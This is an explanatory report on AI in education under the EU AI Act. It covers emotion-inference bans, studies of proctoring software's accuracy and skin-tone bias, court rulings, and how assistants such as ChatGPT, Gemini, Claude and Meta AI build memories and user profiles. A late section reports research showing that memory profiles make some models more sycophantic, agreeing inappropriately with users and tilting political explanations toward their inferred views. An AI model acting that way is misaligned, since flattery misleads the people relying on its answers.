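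Horiuchi proposes that the same rules apply whenever technology attributes a mental state to an identifiable person, whatever the source. Duties would increase with the intrusiveness of the method, the power of the institution and the consequences of the decision. The worst combinations, such as covert inference about core attributes that leads to a serious decision, would be presumed prohibited. This would close the gap, but it would also create duties for an AI tutor that notes "seems frustrated" and shows an easier problem. Horiuchi presents the scheme as a way to classify cases and gives no evidence from practice. For education, a simpler change would be to extend the existing ban to inferences from text when the result affects admission, marks or discipline.

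### Enforcement by late 2026

The bans came into force well before the rules for enforcing them. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), member states were still designating their national authorities in May 2026, and the enforcement rules for Article 5 would apply only from 2 August. Most member states that took part in the consultation saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices, partly because there were few cases to learn from. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission has been able to investigate and enforce the rules on these practices since 2 August.

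No authority appears to have announced a penalty under Article 5 against a school or a maker of educational software by early December 2026. That is weak evidence that schools are complying, because the authorities have had only four months to act and students may not know what a webcam program infers about them.

The closest precedent is a banking case that predates the Act. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank, which had used AI to analyse emotions in recorded customer calls, and ordered it to stop. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority stressed the vulnerable position of employees, much as recital 44 does. The authority applied the GDPR and treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, without deciding that they were biometric. An authority could use the same approach against a school that inferred students' emotions from their typed messages,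 a practice that Article 5(1)(f) doesn't cover as the Commission reads it.

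## Automated exam proctoring

The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions doesn't stop schools from using cameras to look for cheating. Proctoring software does this during exams, mostly ones that students take at home. It records the students, flags behaviour that may be cheating and usually produces a score for staff to review. Many universities bought it in spring 2020, when the pandemic closed their exam halls.

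### From identity check to suspicion score

Before the exam, the student installs a browser extension, holds her identity card up to the webcam and photographs her face. A person or a program compares the photo with the card. Some systems repeat the check during the exam to make sure nobody has taken her place, according to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024). She may also have to show her room or desk on camera, and a locked-down browser stops her from opening other programs.

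During the exam, the software records the student's webcam, microphone, screen and keyboard. In 2020, the University of Amsterdam told its students what Proctorio, a widely used product, would look for. The list includes looking away from the screen a lot, leaving the camera's view, forbidden sounds or browser tabs, a phone, other people, and typing "much more or less than fellow students". It appears in a judgment that Eskens (2021) analyses in *Annotatie bij Hof Amsterdam 1 juni 2021*.

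The last item involves comparing the student with a norm. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali et al., 2021) explains that Proctorio detects abnormal behaviour by measuring how far a student departs from the group's average. A student who works on paper while most others type their calculations looks down more than they do and may collect flags for it, though she wouldn't stand out if they all worked on paper.

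Proctorio combines these signals into a suspicion level from 0 to 100. By default, a level up to 35 is low and a level of 60 or more is high. The teacher chooses which signals count and how much, and can change the settings after the exam. In the Bergmans experiment, giving sound more weight raised one student's level from 36 to 62 for the same recording. Staff then usually watch only the moments the software has marked, according to the student guide *F.A.Q* from Hogeschool Utrecht, a Dutch university.

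A learner model and a suspicion score can use the same data, such as keystroke timing, and both almost certainly profile the student under the GDPR. But a school uses the learner model to decide how to help her, and the suspicion score to decide whether to accuse her of cheating. If the learner model underestimates her skill, her next few answers correct the estimate, whereas nothing she does later in an exam removes an earlier flag. An unusual way of working is a small problem for tutoring software, but proctoring software treats it as evidence against her. *From data subjects to data suspects* (Giannopoulou, Ducato and colleagues, 2023) describes this change in its title.

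### Students who cheated on purpose

Bergmans and colleagues tested Proctorio on 30 computer science students at the University of Twente, who sat a mock exam in a first-year subject. Six had instructions to cheat by technical means of their own choosing, five to act nervously and 19 to behave as usual. Proctorio flagged none of the cheaters. Staff who didn't know the students' roles then reviewed the recordings. They caught one cheater but also suspected one honest student. Proctorio's highest score under the default settings was 51, for an honest student who was behaving as usual.

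The researchers then looked for settings that would expose the cheats they already knew about. For three of the six, no settings could put the student among the highest-scoring 20 percent, the group that another Dutch university recommends checking by hand.

Bergmans and colleagues conclude that Proctorio's ability to detect cheats is close to zero, and compare online proctoring to a placebo. Their experiment included only six cheats, too few to support such a precise conclusion, since a tool that caught 40 percent of cheats would miss all six about one time in twenty. These students also had more technical skill than most, shared ideas and risked nothing if caught. Proctorio didn't flag any honest students, even the nervous ones. The experiment is good evidence that the software misses skilled cheats, but it shows little about careless ones.

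### Flags by skin tone and sex

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) examines the reports that Respondus Monitor, another common product, gave instructors at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020. The study covered 357 students in four large science courses, and the researchers classified each student's skin tone from the photograph taken before the exam.

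| Skin tone | Students | Average flags per exam | Time the software detected a face | Exam time flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 41 | 6.07 | 78% | 7.6% |
| Medium | 187 | 1.91 | 87% | 3.3% |
| Lighter | 129 | 1.19 | 92% | 1.6% |

Most of the gap came from the software failing to detect darker faces and reporting that the student had left the frame. Men and women had similar numbers of flags overall, but women with darker skin were about 5.6 times as likely to get one as women with lighter skin.

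The researchers also watched 298 of the recordings to see whether behaviour explained the difference. They found possible cheating in 12, none of them by Black students, and no significant difference in cheating by skin tone or sex. The software had rated eight of those 12 students as low priority for review and only two as high. It therefore seems to have been both biased and poor at detecting suspicious behaviour.

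Students with darker skin in the study were slightly more often lit from behind or the side, which may explain a little of the gap. The software may also have improved since 2020. The researchers didn't find out whether instructors treated flagged students differently. University records show that staff used the software as supporting evidence in three cheating cases and never as the main evidence.

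Failed face detection can also affect a candidate before the exam starts. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* describes Areeb Khan, a law student whose practice bar exam software could not detect his face and kept reporting poor lighting, even in his bathroom, the brightest room in his flat.

### How well people check the alerts

Companies usually answer these findings by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. In May 2021 the proctoring company ProctorU announced that it would stop selling fully automated proctoring, according to EFF, an American digital rights group. The protection a reviewer offers depends on how often they reject false alerts.

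In *When Machines Mislead* (2025), Duolingo employees Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee tested whether proctors catch false alerts on the company's at-home English exam. The exam software analyses typing rhythm for signs that a candidate is copying text, and proctors then check the recording. The researchers attached fake alerts to 170 sessions in which neither the software nor the proctors had found a problem. The proctors, who didn't know about the test, rejected only 50 percent of the fake alerts.

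Duolingo then told its proctors not to uphold an alert unless the video showed suspicious behaviour. In a second test with 170 other sessions, they rejected 71 percent. But they also rejected more of the genuine alerts, 13 percent instead of 9. Some of those alerts may have been wrong too, so rejecting more of them isn't necessarily worse.

In the first test, proctors rejected 68 percent of fake alerts about Western candidates (American, Canadian and French) but only 18 percent of those about Chinese candidates. The new instructions narrowed the gap, raising the rates to 87 percent for Western candidates and 71 percent for Chinese candidates. The rate for Indian candidates rose from 40 to 58 percent. Each group had 30 people or fewer, so these figures are rough, but they show that human review doesn't remove unequal treatment by itself.

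### How many flags are right

Suppose that 1,000 students take an exam and 2 percent of them cheat. The software catches 80 percent of the cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest students. It therefore flags 16 of the 20 cheats and 49 of the 980 honest students, so only 16 of the 65 flags, about a quarter, are right. In general, if p is the share of students who cheat, c the share of cheats the software catches and w the share of honest students it wrongly flags:

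share of flags that are right = pc / ( pc + (1 − p)w )

The answer depends heavily on how common cheating is.

| Students who cheat | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 30% | 240 | 35 | 87% |

The 30 percent row is plausible. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a review of surveys in which the share of students admitting to cheating in online exams rose from 29.9 percent before the pandemic to 54.7 percent during it. These figures include people who cheated only once and unsupervised exams, so the share in any one proctored exam is probably much lower. But an exam board that believes cheating is common has some reason to trust its flags more.

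Human review improves the result. If reviewers of the 2 percent exam did as well as Duolingo's proctors in the second test, they would dismiss about 35 of the 49 wrong flags and 2 of the 16 correct ones. That would leave 14 honest students and 14 cheats facing an accusation. Even students who are eventually cleared suffer, since those who had been through proceedings for contract cheating (paying someone else to do the work) described "mess, stress and trauma".

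The flag rate was much higher than 5 percent in the largest real example, California's October 2020 bar exam for aspiring lawyers. The software flagged 3,190 of the 8,920 people who took the exam under remote proctoring, or 36 percent. The state bar sent 432 notices of a possible violation and by 8 January had upheld 47, with six pending (ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*). Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* puts the upheld cases at about 1.5 percent of those flagged.

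The other 98.5 percent were not necessarily honest, because the California bar required clear and convincing evidence to uphold a violation. But New York investigated only 13 of its 5,150 remote candidates. Californians are unlikely to have cheated that much more, so the gap probably comes mainly from how each state reviewed the software's flags.

Candidates also had little information to defend themselves with. EFF reported that the notices gave a one-line reason, such as eyes out of the camera's view or no audible sound, and requested a reply within ten days, before candidates could see the video. Many people with the same brand of laptop seem to have been flagged for no sound because the software couldn't use the laptop's microphone.

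### What courts and regulators decided

| Dispute | Decided by | Result | Main issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students v University of Amsterdam | Dutch courts, 2020 and 2021 | Proctorio could stay | Necessity |
| Bocconi University | Italian data protection authority, 2021 | €200,000 fine | Transparency and biometric data |
| *Ogletree v. Cleveland State* | US federal court, 2022 | Room scan unconstitutional | Search |
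| Students v University of Paris 8 | French administrative court, 2022 | TestWe suspended | Necessity |
| Pocornie v VU Amsterdam | Dutch equality body, 2022 and 2023 | Software not discriminatory, complaint handling was | Discrimination |
| eCampus University | Italian data protection authority, 2026 | €50,000 fine | Biometric data |

Two student councils and a student sued the University of Amsterdam over its use of surveillance software (Erasmus Magazine's *Court sides with University of Amsterdam on use of surveillance software*). They lost in June 2020 and again on appeal in June 2021. The appeal court accepted that there was no workable alternative for exams testing factual knowledge while the university's buildings were closed, and that students could otherwise share answers on a large scale. The students suggested recording only occasionally or blurring part of the picture, but the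 judges said this would make it harder for staff to establish afterwards whether someone had cheated.

The court also said that the debate would be wholly different if online exams stopped being necessary. The ruling therefore offers little support to a university that uses the software for convenience while its exam halls are open. Eskens adds that the judges too easily equated a person walking around an exam hall with software that continuously monitors someone's home. She also notes that the case never dealt with discrimination, and suspects that arguments outside privacy law may be the strongest.

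In France, by contrast, students on distance-learning courses at Paris 8 successfully challenged TestWe, which filmed them and analysed the images. In December 2022 an urgent-applications judge in Montreuil suspended its use because of serious doubt that it complied with the GDPR's rule against collecting more data than necessary. The order was provisional, like the Amsterdam rulings. Exam halls had reopened by then, so the argument that had succeeded in Amsterdam was much weaker.

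Italy's regulator fined Bocconi, a private university in Milan that used Respondus to monitor exams, after a student complained. The regulator found that the university had told students too little about the monitoring and had processed biometric data without a legal basis (EDRi's *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams* (2021)). Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, also lists breaches of the rules on impact assessments and on sending data outside the EU. The fine later fell to €150,000, according to Constructor's *How to Run Exam Monitoring in Italy Without Getting Fined* (2026), a page by a company that sells proctoring.

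The Italian regulator lets universities film a student's face during an exam if they need to, but not extract biometric data from the film, monitor her invasively or profile her, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. This would allow a recording for a person to watch, but rule out most of the processing that turns a recording into a suspicion score. The regulator took a similar view of biometrics in January 2026, when it fined eCampus for using facial recognition to check attendance at online courses for teachers (Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor sanctions eCampus on facial recognition in online training*).

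Robin Pocornie, a Black student at VU Amsterdam, complained that Proctorio often failed to detect her face and that she had to shine a lamp on it during exams. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held that she had shown enough to presume discrimination, so the university had to disprove it. In October 2023 the Institute accepted the university's evidence from the exam logs that the software had not disadvantaged her because of her skin colour. But it found that the university had discriminated in how it handled her complaint. The result is consistent with the Louisville study, since a bias across a group may not show up in one person's logs. Such a case can depend heavily on records that only the university and its supplier hold.

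Aaron Ogletree, a student at Cleveland State, a public university in Ohio, objected to a scan of his bedroom before a chemistry test. The scan lasted less than a minute, and he had confidential papers in the room. In August 2022 a federal judge held that it was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people's homes against the government. The ruling doesn't affect private universities, and it would allow a camera that stays pointed at the student. The Amsterdam court treated room scans as a side issue because the university said it had replaced them with a scan of the desk.

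None of these decisions required anyone to test whether the software detects cheating. The Amsterdam court came closest because it considered whether the software was necessary, and software that can't detect cheating can't be necessary for catching it. But the university won on necessity by showing that students could cheat on a large scale without supervision, which doesn't show that the software would catch them.

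### Point 3(d) and the proctor's second opinion

Point 3(d) of the AI Act's Annex III makes a system high-risk if its purpose is to monitor and detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests. The European Commission's draft guidelines apply this to exams at home and in person, and to checks made live or afterwards. A system must both monitor and detect, so a browser that only blocks other programs probably isn't covered, and neither is a camera if only people review its recordings. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that combines facial recognition, keystroke analysis and screen monitoring.

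The Commission limits "tests" to supervised situations that lead to a grade, such as written and oral exams. Checking homework or essays for plagiarism therefore falls outside point 3(d). The same reasoning seems to exclude software that estimates whether AI wrote an essay, although its mistakes can also lead to accusations. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites a study in which such detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of essays by non-native English writers.

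Surprisingly, the draft also exempts some AI systems used to assess suspected cheating. In the Commission's example, a human proctor sees a student repeatedly looking away from the screen or typing oddly, and uses an AI system to confirm or dispel the suspicion. The system, trained on examples of known cheating, reports that her behaviour "is consistent with cheating" and lists unusual keystrokes and mouse movements. The Commission places the system under the filter because it treats it as a tool that improves the result of a completed human activity.

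The exemption is hard to defend because the filter never applies to systems that profile people. This system processes personal data automatically to assess a student's behaviour, one of the aspects listed in the GDPR's definition of profiling. It infers cheating from how closely a student resembles people who have cheated, and the Commission elsewhere describes sorting people by their behaviour patterns in this way as profiling. A company could reply that the system judges one event and not the person, as a speed camera does, but a speed camera measures the offence itself.

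The example also fits the filter's condition badly. The Commission requires the system to refine the result of a finished activity without changing anyone's legal position. A suspicion in the middle of an exam isn't a finished assessment, and a report that confirms it may start a misconduct case. The Commission also stresses that the legislators chose "improve" rather than "review", yet confirming or denying a suspicion is a review.

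One practical argument for the Commission's approach is that using such software to confirm suspicions, instead of screening everyone, may reduce the harm from its bias, as Yoder-Himes and colleagues suggest. If 30 percent of the students suspected by proctors are in fact cheating, the software in the earlier example would be correct for 87 percent of the students it flags, compared with 25 percent when it screens everyone. But this assumes that the software adds independent evidence. If the proctor and the software both react to the same glances away from the screen, the software's flag adds little evidence. Duolingo's proctors also upheld many unfounded alerts.

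This argument might justify lighter duties for such tools, but it doesn't change whether they profile people. If the example stays in the final guidelines, companies will have a reason to sell the same detection software as a tool for confirming suspicions, because most high-risk duties would then no longer apply.

The Commission also exempts software that checks a candidate's identity against her documents. It treats the check as a narrow procedural task because a human proctor decides whether she may continue. This exemption is easier to justify, but Khan's experience suggests that a failed check can stop a candidate before any proctor has looked at the problem. The Italian decisions show that face recognition still needs a legal basis under the GDPR.

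### The case for watching exams

Universities have good reason to supervise exams, because a degree is worth little if nobody can tell who did the work. AI has made supervision more pressing. In August 2026 an MIT committee reported that AI could produce credible answers to almost any undergraduate assignment, including essays, proofs and code. Constantin (2026), in *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*, expects universities to respond with more supervision, and notes that Princeton has dropped an honour code more than a century old.

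Checking work afterwards is a weak substitute for proctoring. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* cites a test of 14 AI-text detectors, all less than 80 percent accurate. Some newer detectors are better, and *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* describes one evaluation in which false positives were rare. But even an accurate detector can't identify AI use in multiple-choice answers.

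There is also some evidence that proctoring deters cheating. In a study of 147 students by Alessio, Malay and colleagues, those monitored by software during tests scored 17 points lower on average than those who were not. In another study, of 648 students, scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points after two online courses introduced webcam proctoring. Less cheating is a likely explanation, but stress may account for part of the drop, and the second study compared students from different years. *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19*, a Dutch study that checked an economics programme for suspicious grades, found no convincing sign that students cheat more in online proctored exams than in supervised halls.

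Students' and teachers' opinions are more mixed. In *Examining the Examiners* (2021), 63 percent of the students surveyed said that proctoring made them less likely to cheat, but 60 percent thought they could still cheat. *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023) reports that, of 26 instructors who had used online proctoring, 42 percent agreed that it made cheating less likely and 65 percent would probably use it again in similar circumstances. One nursing instructor called it the only main way to protect academic integrity at a distance.

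This evidence supports watching students more than it supports scoring them. If the benefit comes from students knowing that someone may look, a university could get much of it by having people watch live or check a random sample of recordings. Bergmans and colleagues suggest having a person supervise small groups live, without recording, and expect this to deter casual cheating equally well. It would take more staff time, but there would be no suspicion score, and point 3(d) wouldn't apply.

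All forms of home supervision are harder now that an AI system can feed a student answers. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) describes oral exams in which an AI system asks each student new questions, so there is no exam paper to leak. But its developers accept that they can't fully prevent a second AI system from coaching a student through a headset, and that a fluent speaker might show no sign of it. They also haven't shown that the grades match those of expert examiners or are equally fair to all groups. In Europe, an AI system that grades students this way would itself be classed as high-risk.

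An exam room with a human invigilator avoids most of these problems. Bocconi University's current privacy notice (2025) lists no monitoring software for in-person exams on paper. For written exams that students take on their own laptops in the classroom, it lists a Respondus browser that locks the screen, with an instructor present. In-person exams don't help students who can't travel because of a disability, a job or childcare. For them, a university still has to choose between a person watching by video and software that scores them.

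## How general-purpose assistants model their users

Proctoring software watches a student during an exam, and tutoring software usually records her work in one subject. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT is not limited to one setting or subject. Suppose the student from the mathematics example, at home, tells ChatGPT she needs help with fractions before her Saturday shift at a bakery. On Sunday she wants help writing to a friend who has stopped replying, and on Monday she asks whether it is normal to feel sick before a test. Together, the three chats suggest her rough age, her job, a failing friendship and perhaps anxiety, even though nobody set out to profile her.

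*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) separates two steps in building a user model from such chats. The first extracts facts that the user stated, such as the Saturday shift, and the second draws conclusions that she never stated, such as the anxiety. Companies usually call the stored facts memories, and the controls they offer mostly apply to these facts.

### Six kinds of user model

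The shortest-lived user model lasts for one conversation. The language model processes the conversation so far each time it answers, so a detail in the first message can shape the tenth reply. The company stores the transcript, which a student using the assistant can read and delete. But if the model treats her as a 16-year-old, the company has no record of it, so she can correct a mistake about her age only if she notices an answer pitched at the wrong age.

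Saved memories are short notes, such as "works Saturdays at a bakery", that the software keeps apart from the chats and feeds into later conversations. The assistant can save a note at the user's request or unprompted. The user can read and delete the notes, but deleting a chat doesn't delete a note that came from it. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user has to delete the note, the chat and any file or connected app that contains a fact to remove it completely.

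Assistants can also use past chats directly, by searching them for passages relevant to a new question or by keeping a running summary of the user. ChatGPT has a background process called "dreaming" that picks out useful information from old chats. In OpenAI's own tests, factual recall rose from 67.9 percent in 2025 to 82.8 percent in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The user can read and correct the summary, but OpenAI warns that it may leave out details that ChatGPT uses.

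A connected account lets the assistant read the user's email, files or photos, which stay in the original service. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced an optional link between Gemini and Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. Disconnecting an app from ChatGPT stops further access, but chats that already used its contents remain. Connected accounts also contain information about other people, so an assistant can receive details of the student's quarrel with their friend even if the friend has never used one.

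The fifth kind is a by-product of how language models work. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, much like the hidden state in deep knowledge tracing, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to facts about the user. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to infer a user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from these numbers in Llama 2, an open model. They showed the estimates on a dashboard beside the chat and let people change them, which changed the answers. People in their user study liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers. None of the four assistants below seems to offer such a display, so their users can't inspect this kind of model.

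Separate classifiers that run outside the conversation also model the user. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the company predicts whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and the general topics discussed. The result is a label on the account rather than a memory, so the memory settings don't control it. When OpenAI introduced the system in January 2026, adults whom it had mistaken for minors could regain full access by proving their age with a selfie, so correcting a prediction they hadn't requested meant handing over more personal data.

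### ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in late 2026

| Assistant | What personalisation can draw on | Sensitive topics | Chats and advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Past chats, saved memories, files, connected apps | Can enter memory if the user mentions them | Inform ads on the Free and Go plans |
| Gemini | Past chats, saved instructions, connected apps | Can shape answers when Memory is on | Don't inform ads |
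| Claude | Chats and tasks, saved as topics | Stay out of memory unless the user opts in | No ads |
| Meta AI | Chats, and activity on Facebook and Instagram | Don't inform ads | Inform ads and feeds |

Memory is on by default for Claude's individual accounts, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic doesn't turn it on by default for organisations on its plan for teachers. Search Engine Journal (2025) reported that Gemini's use of past chats was also on by default when Google introduced it in August 2025. Google now relies on the user's consent for this feature in the EU and the UK. ChatGPT's memory features vary by plan and region.

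The companies differ most over sensitive topics. Claude doesn't store subjects such as health, religion, politics or gender identity by default. Users can allow this, and then see a notice each time Claude saves something sensitive. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which a user may be tired of mentioning every time she asks for recipes. Claude never saves some details, such as government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks.

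Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the accompanying answers explain that, with Memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalise its replies. Users who don't want that can start a temporary chat, and OpenAI gives similar advice. But this leaves users to recognise a sensitive topic before they type. A student who asks about feeling sick before a test, for example, probably thinks of it as a question about school, not as health information.

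All three companies let users view, edit and delete what the assistant has stored, but some controls do less than users might expect from their names. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant refer to a fact less often without deleting its source. ChatGPT can list the chats and files behind an answer, though the list may be incomplete. Even with memory off, OpenAI can use some context in rare, high-risk safety cases. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, but if human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, separated from the user's account, even if the user deletes it.

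Meta AI starts with more information about its users than the others because Meta also runs social networks. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, note that the Meta AI app tailors its answers using people's activity on Facebook and Instagram. A new user may therefore already have a profile when she types her first question.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all added study modes in 2025, which guide students with questions and hints instead of giving them the answer. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's version, it said lessons would match the student's level, judged from questions about her skills and memories of earlier chats. The mode ran on written instructions to the model, with no separate estimate for each skill. A student who practised fractions in March might therefore have a saved note in April that she finds them hard, but no numerical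 score to track her progress.

### Advertising based on chats

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since extended them to other countries. The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI says they don't influence those answers. OpenAI chooses ads based on the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, can also use past chats and memory. Personalised ads were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Users can switch personalisation off, but the current conversation will still affect which ads they see. To remove ads, they have to pay for a higher plan or accept fewer messages and tools on the free one. OpenAI doesn't show ads near conversations about health or politics, or to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors.

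Meta (2025) announced that it would use chats with its AI to personalize ads and feeds in most regions from 16 December 2025. Someone who discusses hiking with Meta AI might see hiking groups and ads for boots. Meta excludes religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership from the topics it uses for ads. Users can adjust which ads they see, but MacRumors (2025) found no way to opt out except by not using the AI. Gizmodo reports that Meta's updated privacy policy also covers information that "you or others" share with its AI, so a user's friends can add to Meta's data about her.

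EPIC, the American privacy group, objects that chats are much more sensitive than ordinary behavioural data because they may reveal relationships, mental health concerns and political views. Meta compares a chat about hiking to liking a hiking page, but people usually like a page where others can see it, and they ask an assistant questions they may not want to ask anyone else. Excluding health as a topic deals with part of the problem, but it wouldn't necessarily cover a month of questions about sleeping badly, cancelling plans and cheap ways to eat.

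OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, such as views and clicks, and never the chats. This protects users, but the ads themselves can reveal something about the person who sees them. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a language model inferred people's gender with 76 percent accuracy from the ads they had seen. It put them in the right age group 41 percent of the time, about twice as often as a guess based on census figures. The study covered ordinary web advertising, but ads based on private conversations would probably reveal at least as much to anyone who could see the screen.

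### What a model can infer, and for whom

Language models can infer a lot from ordinary text. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a post that never states the writer's city or age. The writer complains about a roundabout near the Industrial Area, crowds at the mall before evening prayer and the price of karak, a spiced tea. The writer also remembers coming home from school in 2010 to watch the Asian Games. A reader with enough general knowledge could work out that the writer probably lives in Doha and is about 28 to 33.

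In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues tested how well language models could infer personal attributes from the posts of real Reddit users. The best model guessed attributes such as location, income and sex correctly about 85 percent of the time on its first try, and about 95 percent within three. The researchers had established most of the answers by reading the posts, so the test favoured people whose posts contained clear clues. Later work is sparse. *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, found that only 5.8 percent of the published research it examined dealt with indirect inference.

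Inference was much less accurate in a study of real ChatGPT users. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete chat histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5 percent contained personal information. The researchers removed messages in which people explicitly identified themselves and asked an open model to infer age, gender and country from the remaining messages. The model misidentified half of the women as men. It got the country wrong for about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often placing them in the United States or Britain. It didn't correctly infer the age of anyone 45 or over.

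A stronger model might do better, and the two studies used different kinds of text. But judging by its errors, the model seems to have defaulted to a young, male, Western user when it lacked clear evidence. A woman in Lahore who asks about pay or medicine could get advice meant for a man in Chicago, and nothing on the screen would show why. Removing names and stated ages from chats therefore offers limited protection, because a model may still guess some people's traits correctly and treat others according to a wrong guess.

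### What ends up in memory

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the saved memories of 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly American and European, who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 96 percent of the 2,050 memories on its own, and the other 84 after an explicit request to remember something. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some, but probably too few to change the overall finding.

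About 28 percent of the memories contained what the researchers classed as personal data, such as names or economic circumstances. The share is higher under the GDPR, which treats any note about an identifiable account holder as personal data. Seven percent of the memories contained special categories of data, mostly about health, and 54 percent of the participants had at least one such memory. OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked it to.

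The researchers also found psychological information, including people's desires, beliefs and emotions, in 52 percent of the memories. One memory noted that a user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions. A learner model restricted to skills could not record this. Most of the memories (84 percent) were directly based on what the user had written, so the main problem was that ChatGPT recorded accurate information without being asked, rather than that it made things up.

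These shares are approximate because the language model GPT-4o did the sorting and agreed with human judges only 74 percent of the time. The study also predates OpenAI's current memory system. It is still the best reason not to judge an assistant by its published rules alone. Dash and colleagues tested only ChatGPT, so the same caution applies to Claude's stricter rules on sensitive topics.

### Whether memory makes assistants more flattering

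Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with people or flatter them when it shouldn't. Memory could make this worse, because a model with a record of someone's opinions can more easily tell them what they want to hear.

Jain and colleagues tested whether information about a user makes models more agreeable, using two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American college students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They asked five models for personal advice with and without information from those conversations, and used another model to judge whether the advice was too agreeable. Adding a memory profile, which is a summary of the student based on the chats, raised the rate of over-agreeable answers by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, though Llama became more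 agreeable when it received the chats themselves.

The same study comes closest to showing that a model's answers change with what it infers about the user. Students rated political explanations on a four-point scale for how well they reflected their own views. The explanations moved roughly a quarter to half a point towards a student's views when the model had inferred her politics correctly, but not otherwise. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71 percent of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45 percent. A student who asks for a neutral account of a tax reform may therefore get one that suits her views, even if she didn't mention her politics in the question.

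*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a larger test by researchers at Meta, supports the finding about agreement. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages that invited agreement, each for a particular invented person, and sent them to 14 models. They counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, from roughly 22 to 29 percent. A profile of a different person made little difference, and a long conversation about mathematics and science slightly reduced inappropriate agreement.

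All 14 models agreed more when given the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Developers can largely avoid the problem, then, although a low starting rate also leaves less room for an increase to show. The effect shrank when 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of other conversation separated the profile from the question. Real memories are also less complete than the invented profiles, so the size of the effect for ordinary users is uncertain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that assistants leave the profile out when a question calls for correction. That would suit a student checking her fractions, since her belief that she is good at mathematics doesn't affect whether 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5.

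### What users know and accept

People are poor at predicting what a model can infer about them. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts that each revealed one of eight attributes, such as income or place of birth. Participants did only slightly better than chance at identifying the attribute. When they rewrote the texts to hide it, they succeeded 28 percent of the time. Paraphrasing was their most common method and worked worst, while making the text vaguer worked better. ChatGPT was better than the participants at rewriting the texts, but using it for this means giving it the original text.

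People aren't necessarily upset to learn what an assistant can infer about them. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that drew inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users, who then rated 215 of the inferences. Their average comfort score was 4 out of 5, and they judged 77 percent of the inferences accurate. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Some objected because the inference was wrong. One had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool took a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Another had made a single request that the tool treated as a habit, and wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time." Others accepted that an inference was right but saw no reason for the system to have it.

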